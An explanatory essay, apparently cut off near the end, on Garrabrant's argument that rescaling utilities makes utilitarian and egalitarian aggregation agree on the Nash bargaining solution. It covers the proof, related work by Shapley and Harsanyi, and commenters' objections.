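# Garrabrant's "Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism": combining people's preferences by the geometric mean

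## The problem: adding up preferences that have no common unit

Preference aggregation is the task of turning several people's preferences into one choice for all of them. A utilitarian adds up how well each option satisfies each person and takes the option with the largest total. An egalitarian takes the option whose worst-off person does best. The two often disagree. In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (LessWrong, 21 November 2022), Garrabrant argued that the units of everyone's utility can be set so that both pick the same action. This works if each person has a weight in the total and a zero point (the level of satisfaction that counts as utility 0 for that person), the group can choose at random between options, and some action would leave everyone above zero.

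That action is the Nash bargaining solution, a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 for two parties who must agree on an option. Garrabrant describes the essay as "mostly propaganda" for it. The essay is the first of eight posts in a sequence called *Geometric Rationality*. On the page that introduces the sequence, Garrabrant (2022) uses that name for a cluster of techniques that tend to maximize a geometric expectation, an average that multiplies values together instead of adding them. The first essay maximizes an expected logarithm, which leads to the same choice. The term "geometric expectation" first appears two posts later, in Garrabrant's *The Geometric Expectation* (2022).

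### Why utility has no natural zero or unit

A utility function represents one person's preferences by assigning a number to each outcome. Economists usually build it from the person's preferences over lotteries, which are choices that lead to different outcomes with stated probabilities. If those preferences meet the consistency conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944 (the VNM axioms), one can choose the numbers so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

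The numbers are partly arbitrary, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) makes plain. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Two scales fit these preferences equally well:

- Amsterdam 0, Bangkok 3/4, Cardiff 1, since 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4
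- Amsterdam 1, Bangkok 4, Cardiff 5, since 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 5 = 4

Multiplying the first scale by 4 and adding 1 gives the second. Multiplying a person's utilities by any positive number and adding any constant leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. The lotteries do determine the ratios between gaps in utility, so Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on every scale.

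The leftover freedom is harmless for one person's decisions, but it matters when there are two travellers. Suppose both rank the cities this way and are indifferent to the same lottery, but one would love Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option. Only one of them can go to Cardiff, and the other will go to Bangkok. Their preferences over holidays cannot settle which arrangement yields more total satisfaction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the problem might remain even if the two agreed about every possible option and every lottery. Garrabrant concludes that interpersonal comparisons of utility "don't make sense" until someone has put the different utility functions into comparable units.

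### Two rules behind one veil

Garrabrant introduces both rules through the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which you choose for a group without knowing which member you are. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, credits the utilitarian form of the argument to the economists William Vickrey (1945) and John Harsanyi (1953), who arrived at it independently. Vickrey's chooser keeps their own tastes but does not know what income they will have. Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, started from much the same set-up. In 1955 he extended the ignorance to tastes, so that the chooser judges each person's position by that person's attitudes. If every identity is equally likely and the chooser maximizes expected utility, the chooser ranks options by the plain average of everyone's utilities.

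A thicker veil of ignorance is central to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People behind it know general facts about psychology and economics, but no particular facts about themselves or their society, not even what they value in life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Original Position*, Rawls held that they should not gamble on probabilities. They should choose the principles whose worst outcome is better than that of any alternative, a rule called maximin. Harsanyi thought this irrational and insisted that a chooser with no information should treat every position as equally likely.

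Garrabrant's chooser knows everyone's preferences, as Harsanyi's does, and is uncertain only about which person they are. The chooser can follow either decision rule. U₁(a), …, Uₙ(a) are the expected utilities of the n people if the group takes action a, which may be a lottery. The weights p₁, …, pₙ are the chooser's probabilities of being each person.

The utilitarian rule is to choose the action that maximizes

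p₁U₁(a) + … + pₙUₙ(a).

Garrabrant calls this quantity "expected expected utility" because it averages twice, once over what might happen in the world and once over who you might be.

The egalitarian rule is to choose the action that maximizes

the smallest of U₁(a), …, Uₙ(a).

Here the chooser is pessimistic only about which person they will be, and still averages over chance events in the world. This matters when two people want one indivisible prize. An egalitarian will toss a coin for it, because each person then has a 50% chance, whereas giving the prize to one person leaves the other with none. A utilitarian gains nothing from the toss, because the total under a lottery is an average of the totals under its outcomes and so can't exceed the best of them.

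The rule also deserves its name, at least roughly, because it allows randomizing. Suppose one of two people has the lower expected utility, and some other action would give that person more. Mixing in a small probability of that action raises the minimum, so the original choice was not the best available. So with two people, the best choice either gives both the same expected utility or gives the worse-off person as much as any action could.

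If someone's utility has hit its ceiling, the minimum can't rise any further, and plain maximin is indifferent to what happens to everyone else. Garrabrant's full proposal therefore works in tiers. The first step is to maximize the minimum. The next is to find the people who could still gain without anyone falling below that minimum, maximize the minimum among them, and repeat. Economists call this kind of refinement leximin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economics and Economic Justice* (2004) illustrates it with three distributions of well-being, (1, 2, 5), (1, 3, 5) and (1, 3, 6). Maximin ranks them equally because the worst-off person has 1 in each, while leximin ranks each above the one before. Garrabrant admits that his tiers are not obviously well defined for infinitely many people and sets that case aside.

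### Three unknowns

Neither formula can be used until someone supplies the weights, the zero points and the scaling factors. A scaling factor is the positive number that sets the unit of a person's utility. A small example shows which results depend on which of these inputs. Ann and Ben have equal weights, and the group must choose between options X and Y. Ben always prefers Y, and only the numbers representing his preferences change.

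| Ben's utilities | X (Ann, Ben) | Y (Ann, Ben) | Utilitarian picks | Egalitarian picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first given | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | X (average 2.5 against 2) | Y (minimum 2 against 1) |
| Multiplied by 4 | 4, 4 | 2, 8 | Y (average 5 against 4) | X (minimum 4 against 2) |
| Raised by 3 | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | X (average 4 against 3.5) | X (minimum 4 against 2) |

Allowing lotteries between X and Y would not change any of these choices. Changing Ben's unit reverses both rules' choices, in opposite directions. Changing his zero point reverses only the egalitarian's choice, because adding a constant to Ben's utilities changes the average by the same amount under every option. So both rules need scaling factors, but the utilitarian also needs weights and the egalitarian also needs zero points.

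Garrabrant warns that a utilitarian has two separate decisions to make: how likely you are to be Ben, which sets his weight, and how much a unit of Ben's utility amounts to. They are easy to confuse because the formula uses only the product of the two, so quadrupling Ben's unit has the same effect on the choice as quadrupling his weight relative to Ann's. Mongin finds the same ambiguity in Harsanyi's argument. If you rescale one person's utility function but not the others', every axiom still holds, but the weights are no longer equal.

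Garrabrant thinks we can make some progress on choosing the weights. He regards how strongly you should have expected to find yourself being a given person as closer to an empirical question, tied to where prior probabilities come from in general. He rejects equal weights because people "exist to different extents", especially if the group includes future people who may never be born. The existing defence of equal weights is weak. Mongin notes that Vickrey gave no reason for them and that Harsanyi in effect relied on Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities under complete ignorance and faces well-known objections. But Garrabrant doesn't work out an alternative, and "empirical" seems too strong a word for a probability that no observation could obviously correct.

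Garrabrant suggests setting the zero points by finding a default world that the group could reach, so that everyone can get at least zero at once. He hopes that work on the boundaries between agents might help to identify it. He writes "I got nothing" about the scaling factors, which is the more awkward gap because both rules depend on them. A commenter, tailcalled, proposed using the burden of taking an action as a common unit, while conceding that this might not be a good solution. It would need a further argument that the same effort burdens two people equally, which is the original problem again. Another commenter, abramdemski, read "I got nothing" as rhetorical, since the essay goes on to propose its own scaling.

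Garrabrant uses two *Sesame Street* characters to show how much the choice of rule matters. Cookie Monster gets "a bazillion utility" from every cookie. This far outweighs everyone else's share of the total, so a utilitarian should devote nearly all resources to supplying him with cookies. Philosophers call such a being a utility monster, after a thought experiment that Robert Nozick published in 1974 to criticize utilitarianism. The corresponding example for egalitarianism is Oscar the Grouch, who hates everything. His utility ranges from zero in the worst possible world to one bazillionth of a unit in the best. As long as everyone else can have more than that, Oscar is always the worst off, so an egalitarian should devote nearly all resources to raising his utility within that tiny range.

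Nozick's utility monster really does get more out of resources than other people. Garrabrant's Cookie Monster, however, can be an ordinary person whose utilities have been multiplied by a huge number, and his Oscar can be one whose utilities have been divided by it. Neither change affects what the person would choose.

### Objections to the definitions

Several readers objected to how the problem is set up. Anthony DiGiovanni pointed out that utilitarians usually want to maximize welfare, whereas Garrabrant's utilitarian wants to satisfy goals. If somebody kicks a puppy and DiGiovanni never hears of it, that thwarts DiGiovanni's goals but, on many reasonable views, doesn't affect DiGiovanni's welfare. And if 99.99% of agents wanted only paperclips, few utilitarians would feel obliged to make them, except for strategic reasons.

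Caspar Oesterheld answered that usage differs by field. Social choice theorists nearly always mean the satisfaction of preferences, while philosophers are more likely to mean pleasure and pain. He attributed this to the VNM axioms, which give numerical preferences a fairly solid foundation that numerical pleasure lacks. Garrabrant agreed that he should have included a disclaimer, but doubted that one can cleanly set strategic reasons aside. DiGiovanni replied by describing two worlds full of unfeeling paperclip-makers. In one they have as much bargaining power as anybody else, and in the other they are all shut in a box. On many value systems, the first world might give you a reason to make paperclips, but the second does not.

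The objection seems right, and it limits what the essay can show. Garrabrant's argument is about reconciling preferences. A utilitarian who believes that welfare has natural units, the same for everybody, doesn't need to choose a scaling factor, though according to Oesterheld that belief has little support.

Charlie Steiner went further and denied that people have utility functions. Humans are physical systems, and assigning a person a utility function is a way of modelling them. The best model depends on which descriptions count as simple, which in turn depends on the choice of a universal Turing machine, the idealized computer that runs the descriptions. People can therefore disagree about what somebody "really wants" with no way to settle it. On this view, people who imagine themselves behind the veil bring their own modelling assumptions with them, so their position is not neutral. Steiner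 suggested that an agent might exploit this by adopting assumptions under which it alone counts as the sort of agent that would endorse them.

Garrabrant's essay already concedes part of this. It treats preferences as real and utility functions as a convenient way to represent them, and it assumes that the preferences satisfy the VNM axioms. Steiner's doubt extends to the preferences themselves. The essay has no answer to that, but neither does any other proposal that takes people's preferences as its input.

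Mongin raises a related worry that arises even when there is no doubt about what people want. Two observers who know everything about a rich man with expensive tastes and a poor man with modest ones may still disagree about which it would be better to be, and the theory does not rule this out. Each observer then reaches a separate utilitarian formula, with their own utility numbers for everybody. This counts against Harsanyi, who needed all observers to agree. It also supports Garrabrant's aim of setting the units without asking any observer to compare one person's satisfaction with another's.

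A commenter called SMK objected that maximin is a controversial and nonstandard definition of egalitarianism. Maximin is the decision theory behind Rawls's account of justice, and whether that account is egalitarian is disputed. SMK cited Roemer (2001), in *Egalitarianism against the Veil of Ignorance*. Roemer added information and an axiom of neutrality to Harsanyi's set-up and derived a single rule for society, under which disabled people would give resources to able ones. This is good evidence that a veil of ignorance does not produce equality by itself, but weaker evidence against maximin, because Roemer was extending Harsanyi's argument, not Rawls's.

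Garrabrant's egalitarian differs from Rawls. Rawls compared people by their shares of primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, rather than by their utilities, a difference that economists were slow to notice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He also defended maximin only for a single, irrevocable choice of basic institutions, in which the guaranteed minimum is tolerable and the alternatives might turn out intolerably, whereas Garrabrant applies it to whatever the group has to decide. These differences don't affect the mathematics, which needs only the formula, but an egalitarian could accept the proof and still deny that it was about egalitarianism. Garrabrant leaves some room for this objection by offering a stricter standard, that everyone ends up with the same utility, which he calls "arguably the true spirit of egalitarianism".

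Garrabrant says that the egalitarian does not need the weights. In a last correction, the commenter jsd pointed out that the egalitarian can ignore the sizes of the weights but must still know which people have weights above zero, in order to take the minimum over them. This matters most for the uncertain future people who made Garrabrant reject equal weights. A utilitarian can give such a person a weight of one in a million and nearly ignore them, but an egalitarian who includes them at all must count them fully when finding who is worst off.

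## The scaling at which the two rules agree

Garrabrant has no independent source for the scaling factors, so he starts from a rule whose answer doesn't depend on them. He then finds the scaling at which a utilitarian and an egalitarian would both accept that answer.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who could cooperate in more than one way, such as an employer and a labor union. He set each person's utility to zero for the case where they fail to cooperate, and concluded that they should agree on the option with the largest product of utilities. Garrabrant uses a version for any number of people with unequal weights, which economists call the weighted Nash solution, as in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025). Among the options that leave nobody below zero, it picks the one that maximizes

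U₁(a)^p₁ × … × Uₙ(a)^pₙ.

Because the weights add up to 1, this is the weighted geometric mean of the utilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

p₁ log U₁(a) + … + pₙ log Uₙ(a).

A larger number always has a larger logarithm, so the same option maximizes both expressions. Garrabrant uses the second, which he describes as the expected logarithm of expected utility. With two people and equal weights, the geometric mean is the square root of Nash's product, so both lead to the same choice.

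Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by 4 multiplies every option's product by the same factor (4 raised to the power of Ben's weight). In the logarithmic form, it adds the same constant to every option. Either way, the ranking of the options doesn't change. Adding a constant to Ben's utilities can change the ranking, because it raises some products by a larger proportion than others. So the rule needs weights and zero points but no scaling factors.

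Nash's example is a swap between Bill and Jack, who have goods but no money. Under his rule, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's numbers, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56. If Jack's numbers were tripled, the first swap would have both the higher total and the higher product.

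Nash derived the formula from conditions that he thought a fair bargain should meet. Matveenko, in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights, and Implementation of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, gives the usual modern list of four:

- Pareto optimality: the parties don't settle for an option if another would be better for both.
- Symmetry: if exchanging the two people's places leaves the set of possible utilities unchanged, both get the same utility.
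- Scale invariance: changing the unit of someone's utility doesn't change the choice.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the choice.

Nash built scale invariance into his set-up and listed only the other three conditions as assumptions about the solution. Without symmetry, the remaining conditions give the weighted formula. Economists usually interpret its exponents as bargaining powers, while Garrabrant interprets them as probabilities of being each person.

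The last condition has caused the most argument. Aumann (1983), in *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, conceded that it is unconvincing if the solution is meant to be an average of what might happen, since removing possibilities can change an average. But he found it compelling if the solution is meant to be a reasoned compromise. He recalled a committee that had chosen one of three candidates to speak at a symposium. When he remembered that one of the other two would have been unavailable, he suggested reopening the discussion. His colleagues, including one who had recently attacked the condition in public, took this as a joke.

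### The theorem and its proof

People's utilities can be scaled so that the utilitarian rule and the egalitarian rule both recommend the Nash bargaining solution. This holds if everyone has a positive weight and a zero point, lotteries over the choices are allowed, and some choice gives everyone more than zero. A best choice must also exist, which Nash ensured by assuming that the set of attainable utilities is compact (closed and bounded).

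Given any scaling factors, the Nash solution is the action A with the highest expected logarithm of utility. Everyone gets more than zero utility under A, because the logarithm falls without limit as a utility approaches zero. The utilities under A are also unique. If two actions with different utilities tied for first place, tossing a coin between them would beat both, because the logarithm of an average is higher than the average of the logarithms.

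If we divide each person's utilities by what that person gets under the Nash solution A, everyone gets exactly 1 under A. A is still the Nash solution after this rescaling, because changing the units of anyone's utility doesn't affect it.

**Check the utilitarian.** The weighted average under A is 1. Suppose that some action B had a higher average, 1 + ε. Consider a lottery that gives B with probability t and A otherwise, and write uᵢ for person i's expected utility under it. A reader called martinkunev asked which functions Garrabrant differentiates at this point. They are the average utility and the average logarithm, both as functions of t. Their derivatives are

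p₁u₁′ + … + pₙuₙ′ for the average utility, and

p₁u₁′/u₁ + … + pₙuₙ′/uₙ for the average logarithm.

When t is 0, every uᵢ equals 1, so the average utility and the average logarithm have the same derivative. The average utility rises in a straight line from 1 to 1 + ε as t goes from 0 to 1, so its derivative is ε. The average logarithm therefore also starts rising at rate ε, and a small enough chance of B gives a higher average logarithm than A. But A has the highest average logarithm possible, so B can't exist. The argument works even if B would leave somebody below zero, since a small enough chance of B keeps everyone above zero.

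This step requires lotteries. Suppose A gives two people a utility of 1 each, and B gives them 3 and 0.1. B has the higher average but the lower product, 0.3 against 1. A coin toss between A and B gives them expected utilities of 2 and 0.55, with a product of 1.1, so A is not the Nash solution once the group can toss coins.

The egalitarian rule maximizes the minimum, which can be at most 1. The group can reach that only by giving everyone exactly 1, because an action that gave everyone at least 1 and somebody more would have an average above 1, which the previous step ruled out.

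Most of this was already in Nash's paper. To prove his theorem, he rescaled the utilities so that the solution became (1, 1), and used the same mixing argument to show that no option has a total above 2. The egalitarian half follows, because two people with more than 1 each would have a total above 2. Nash instead used the bound to enclose all the options in a symmetrical square, where Pareto optimality and symmetry select (1, 1), and then removed the extra options using the independence condition.

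### Ann and Ben again

Ann and Ben have equal weights and three new options.

| Option | Original utilities (Ann, Ben) | Average | Rescaled utilities (Ann, Ben) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 0 | 5 | 1.25, 0 | 0.63 |
| Y | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0, 1.67 | 0.83 |
| Z | 8, 0.6 | 4.3 | 1, 1 | 1 |

On the original numbers, the utilitarian picks X. The egalitarian picks a lottery with about an 88% chance of Y and a 12% chance of Z, which gives Ann and Ben an expected utility of about 0.95 each. The Nash solution is Z, where the product of their utilities is 4.8, and no lottery has a higher one. Dividing Ann's utilities by 8 and Ben's by 0.6 gives the rescaled columns, where the utilitarian and the egalitarian both pick Z.

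With Ann's unit fixed, the utilitarian rule picks Z if Ben's utilities are multiplied by any number between 3⅓ and 20. The egalitarian rule picks Z only if the multiplier is exactly 13⅓, which is 8 divided by 0.6.

Without Z, the Nash solution is a coin toss between X and Y, which gives Ann 5 and Ben 0.5. Dividing their utilities by those amounts turns X into (2, 0) and Y into (0, 2). The average scaled utility is then 1 under X, Y and every lottery between them. The egalitarian rule selects only the coin toss, while the utilitarian rule ranks it equal to giving Ann her favorite option for certain. The two rules can therefore "agree" in the theorem's sense even when one has a single best option and the other has a tie.

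The weights still matter in this case. If Ann's weight were 3/4, the Nash solution would give X a 75% chance, and after rescaling the utilitarian would again be indifferent.

Losing Z also changed the units. One unit on Ben's original scale counted for 13⅓ of Ann's while Z was available and for 10 afterwards, although neither person's preferences had changed. Because the scaling factors depend on the available options as well as on the people, they can't measure how much satisfaction each person feels. Whether equality in these units is fair is a separate question.

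### When the agreement is unique

In the comments, Caspar Oesterheld restated the result as the claim that the Nash solution is the almost unique outcome that both rules would choose under some common rescaling. He then asked whether Garrabrant had proved the uniqueness. The proof shows that the Nash solution has this property, but doesn't rule out other outcomes that have it too. Garrabrant agreed, said that his original claim might have been wrong, and corrected the post.

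His reply includes a counterexample with three equally weighted people. The first person's utility, a, can be anything up to 1, whatever happens to the others. The other two share a tradeoff, with b² + c² at most 1. The Nash solution sets a to 1 and gives the other two about 0.71 each. But suppose we divide the first person's utilities by 10, and multiply the second's by 0.6 and the third's by 0.8. The utilitarian now picks a = 1, b = 0.6 and c = 0.8. In the new units the three people get 0.1, 0.36 and 0.64. The first person is the worst off and can't get any more, so plain maximin also accepts this outcome. Other scaling factors would make both rules accept other divisions between the second and third person.

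The solution is unique again if the egalitarian also requires everyone to end up with the same utility. If an outcome meets this stricter standard and the utilitarian accepts it, we can choose the common unit so that everyone gets 1. Since the utilitarian accepts the outcome, no action gives an average utility above 1. The average of the logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, so no action gives an average logarithm above log 1, which is 0. This outcome reaches 0, so it is the Nash solution. Only the utilities are unique, since several actions may produce them.

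With two people, plain maximin is enough to determine the outcome. If their utilities are unequal, the worse-off person must already have as much utility as any action could give them. We can then scale up that person's utility until the two are equal. This gives more weight in the utilitarian sum to someone who is already at their maximum, so the outcome remains optimal under both rules, and the equal-utility argument shows that it is the Nash solution.

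Garrabrant was unsure what happens under his tiered version of egalitarianism, which raises the utility of the next worst-off people when the minimum can't rise. The tiers remove the extra solutions in his example, because the egalitarian would then equalize the second and third person, but they don't always leave a unique solution. Suppose three equally weighted people choose between P, worth 1, 1 and 10 to them, and Q, worth 0, 3 and 7. The utilitarian picks P, with a total of 12 against 10. The tiered egalitarian also picks P, because any chance of Q would lower the first person's expected utility below 1. Yet the Nash solution is a lottery with about a 16% chance of Q, and the two rules also agree on that lottery under a different scaling. Garrabrant's result therefore singles out the Nash solution for larger groups only if egalitarianism strictly requires equality.

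### Shapley's earlier result

Garrabrant remarks that his argument isn't the standard one for Nash bargaining, and he doesn't cite a source for it. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley had the central idea more than fifty years earlier. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, a colloquium paper published in 1969, Shapley (1967) distinguished two aims people may have when comparing utilities in a negotiation. One is efficiency, meaning the largest total, and the other is equity in sharing the gains. He accepted an outcome as the value of a game only if some set of scaling factors made it both efficient and equitable.

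Shapley's theory also covers games in which smaller groups can make their own deals. As Aumann describes the procedure, you choose scaling factors, pretend that people can transfer scaled utility to one another like money, and calculate each person's fair share. If the real group can reach that division without transfers, that division is a solution. In a pure bargaining problem, nobody gains unless everyone agrees, so the fair shares are equal shares of the largest total. An attainable outcome with those shares satisfies both of Garrabrant's rules. Aumann therefore counts Nash's solution as an instance of Shapley's.

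Rachmilevitch (2023), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution*, credits Shapley with showing that, among solutions unaffected by changes of unit, only Nash's meets both objectives under some scaling. According to Matveenko, Yaari (1981) later interpreted Shapley's two criteria as utilitarian and egalitarian. Salamanca Lugo, in *A Note on the Free Disposal Assumption and the Egalitarian Solutions*, calls the two-person result very well known and cites theorems by Harsanyi (1963) and Myerson (1991).

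Matveenko also proves a version with unequal weights, in which the utilitarian sum multiplies each person's utility by their bargaining power times their egalitarian scaling factor. Garrabrant likewise separates this multiplier into those two numbers. Matveenko's proof relies on a smooth boundary to the set of attainable utilities, while Garrabrant's also covers corners such as Ann and Ben's option Z. The newest part of Garrabrant's essay is its interpretation, which treats the weights as the chances of being each person and bases both rules on a single veil of ignorance.

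Shapley's attitude to comparing utilities was close to Garrabrant's. He began *Utility comparison and the theory of games* (1988), a reprint of the paper, by acknowledging that most people considered such comparisons an unsound basis for a theory, but he defended them as a derived concept, implicit in the solution. Matveenko interprets Shapley's scaling factors as similar to exchange rates, which emerge from trade.

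A group might try to find the right scaling by trial and error. Matveenko studies a process for two people that alternates between the rules. The group starts from some outcome and scales the utilities so that a utilitarian would choose it. It then moves to the outcome an egalitarian would choose at that scaling, and repeats. Suppose the attainable utilities b and c are bounded by the quarter circle b² + c² = 1, and the group starts at (0.6, 0.8). The process moves to (0.8, 0.6), then back, and alternates between the two forever. With an exponent between 1 and 2 in place of the 2, it converges to the Nash solution, and with an exponent above 2, it moves away from it. So alternating between the rules may not lead the group to the scaling at which they agree, but the group can avoid this problem by maximizing the product of the utilities directly.

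### Where the Nash solution lies when the rules disagree

If someone supplies the units, the utilitarian and egalitarian rules will usually recommend different outcomes. With two people, the Nash solution lies between those outcomes. Scaling up Ben's utilities moves the utilitarian choice towards outcomes Ben prefers and the egalitarian choice towards outcomes Ann prefers, because Ben now looks better off. Rescaling doesn't change the Nash solution, and at the right scaling both rules choose it.

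Rachmilevitch proves this for two people who divide a pie and gain less utility from each extra slice than from the one before. Suppose the first person's utility is the square root of their share, and the second's is the fourth root of theirs. The first person then gets about 62% of the pie under the egalitarian solution, about 69% under the utilitarian solution, and about 67% under the Nash solution.

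Rachmilevitch argued in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* (2015) that the Nash solution is closer to the utilitarian solution than to the egalitarian one, but in 2023 he concluded that this depends on the case. His test divides the rate at which a person's utility rises with their share by that utility. At the Nash solution this ratio is the same for both people. If it is below 1, the solution lies on the utilitarian side of a midpoint that he defines, and if it is above 1, on the egalitarian side. In the example the ratio is 0.75, so the Nash solution is closer to the utilitarian one.

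A weakness of this test is that the cutoff of 1 depends on treating the whole pie as one unit. If we measured shares in percentage points, the ratio would be a hundred times smaller, and divisions that had counted as nearer the egalitarian choice could count as nearer the utilitarian one, even though no one's slice had changed. The finding that the Nash solution lies between the other two doesn't depend on the choice of unit.

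The result depends on there being only two people. Rachmilevitch gives a three-person case that, in its simplest form, amounts to a lottery for one prize. Suppose the prize is worth 10 to the first person, 6 to the second and 1 to the third. The utilitarian rule gives it to the first person, so the second gets nothing. The egalitarian rule gives the third person by far the best chance, so that everyone's expected utility is about 0.79. The Nash solution gives each person a one-third chance, so the second person's expected utility is 2, more than under either of the other rules.

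*Egalitarianism, utilitarianism, and the Nash bargaining solution* (2019) reports a similar difference between two people and three. It considers the condition that when a group gains new options, the total must rise if the minimum falls, and the minimum must rise if the total falls. For two people, the Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies this condition and some standard axioms, but for three or more, no rule satisfies them all. So in larger groups, the two rules can still agree on the Nash solution after rescaling, but it isn't always a compromise between what they recommend in units fixed beforehand.

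## Is the result fair, and is it rational?

Utilities can be rescaled so that everyone gets exactly 1 under the Nash solution, but the same can be done for any other option that leaves everyone above zero. Utilities of 1 and 1,000 can be rescaled to (1, 1), and so can utilities of 8 and 0.6. Equal utility in Garrabrant's sense is therefore no reason to prefer the Nash solution to those other options.

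The utilitarian half of the theorem picks out the Nash solution. In terms of the original numbers, it means that no move away from that solution brings percentage gains that outweigh the percentage losses, when each person's percentage is multiplied by their weight. Closed Limelike Curves, a LessWrong commenter who dislikes the name "geometric rationality", points out that the technique already has other names, including "the proportional-fair rule". That name better describes what the rule equalizes, since a 10% loss counts the same whoever suffers it, however much or little they have at stake.

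The Nash solution can give very bad results. Suppose there is one dose of a drug, which would either save Ann's life or cure Ben's headache, and neither gets it unless they agree. Each has a utility of 0 without the drug and 1 with it. Giving it to either person makes the product of their utilities 0, while tossing a coin gives each an expected utility of 1/2 and makes the product 1/4. The Nash solution is therefore to toss a coin between saving Ann's life and curing Ben's headache, and it would be the same if Ann's utilities were multiplied by a million.

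Few people would call that fair. A utilitarian who accepts any comparison between the two would give Ann the drug, and so would an egalitarian who thinks that dying is worse than having a headache. Garrabrant says that even someone with a principled way of comparing utilities might want Nash bargaining "for the sake of fairness", but doesn't develop the point. One advantage of Nash bargaining is that nobody gains by exaggerating how strongly they feel overall, as Ben might by calling his headache unbearable, because that only changes the unit their utility is measured in.

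The Nash solution also does better when the group settles more decisions at once. Suppose Ann and Ben agree on a policy for two days. On the first, Ann's life is at stake and Ben has a headache, and on the second their positions are reversed. Each values survival at 1,000 and relief from a headache at 1. Giving the drug to whoever is dying gives each of them 1,000, while tossing a coin each day gives each an expected 500.5. The Nash solution therefore saves both lives. It needs no comparison between people to do so, as it would in the one-day case, because each person weighs their own life against their own headache.

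### What the zero point decides

Ann and Ben have $100 to divide, and both value money linearly. If they get nothing without an agreement, Ann's share x should maximize x(100 − x), so they get $50 each. If Ann can fall back on $20, x should maximize (x − 20)(100 − x), so she gets $60, which is $10 more even though she never uses the fallback. Both are then $40 better off than without a deal.

Ann can do just as well with a threat. If she has nothing to fall back on but can make Ben lose $20 when talks fail, the product is x(120 − x), which is largest at x = 60, so she again gets $60.

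*Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a later LessWrong post that works through Garrabrant's sequence, observes that the veil of ignorance suggests setting the zero point where nobody gets anything, rather than where talks break down. The split is then $50 each, whatever Ann could have had elsewhere. The theorem holds for both zero points, so it doesn't settle whether bargaining power should count. The post also notes that breakdown is hard to define for three or more people, since some of them might go ahead without the rest. It avoids this problem by assuming that if anyone refuses, everyone acts alone.

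The split can also favor the rich when neither person would get anything without a deal. Suppose Ben is poor, and his utility is the square root of his dollars, while Ann's is still linear. The Nash solution gives Ann about $67 and Ben about $33. The first few dollars matter so much to Ben that a third of the money already gives him more than half the utility he could get from all of it. The rule gives him less as a result, though this seems a reason to give him more.

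### Why Harsanyi's theorem excludes the coin toss

In 1955 Harsanyi gave a second argument for utilitarianism, which doesn't need a veil of ignorance. His aggregation theorem has three conditions:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the VNM axioms.
- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. By the third condition, it can depend only on everyone's expected utilities. If the group tosses a coin between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of what the two would give them. By the second condition, the group's utility must also be the average of its utilities for the two lotteries. Only weighted sums plus a constant behave this way under every mixture. The theorem doesn't determine the weights,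 so it doesn't solve the problem of units.

A group that meets Harsanyi's conditions never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its outcomes, and neither does the utilitarian with one indivisible prize. But in the drug example, the Nash rule ranks the coin toss strictly above both outcomes. The rule satisfies Harsanyi's first and third conditions, so it must violate the second.

It does so by violating the independence axiom, which requires that mixing the same third option, with the same probability, into two options doesn't change which is preferred. Giving the drug to Ann ties with giving it to Ben, since both have a product of 0. Mixing a 50% chance that Ben gets it into each option turns the first into a coin toss, with a product of 1/4, but leaves the second unchanged, so the coin toss now ranks strictly higher.

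This axiom is easy to confuse with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is about removing options and which the Nash solution satisfies.

### The couple and the job offer

Garrabrant accepts the violation and argues that the axiom is wrong. In his example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, are choosing where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. With only those options, they would choose Boston. Then Bob learns that he might get a job in California, which he would like far more than either city and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. They estimate an 80% chance of an offer and will go if it comes. They decide to move to Atlanta if it doesn't, because the chance of California already makes Bob so well off in expectation.

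Garrabrant gives no utilities, so these are only illustrative:

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.4 | 16.8 |

Boston ranks above Atlanta, but adding the same chance of California to both options reverses the order. Choosing Atlanta as the fallback lowers Bob's expected utility by 0.2, or about 2%, and raises Alice's by 0.2, or 10%. If the couple must name a single fallback city, they choose Atlanta whenever the chance of California is above one in nine.

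The standard objection is that someone could exploit them so that they lose money whatever happens. Suppose they start with Boston as their fallback. A bookmaker offers to change it to Atlanta for a penny, and they accept. If the job comes through, they have paid for nothing. If it doesn't, the bookmaker offers to change Atlanta back to Boston for another penny. They prefer Boston when those are the only options, so they pay again and end up where they would have gone without either trade.

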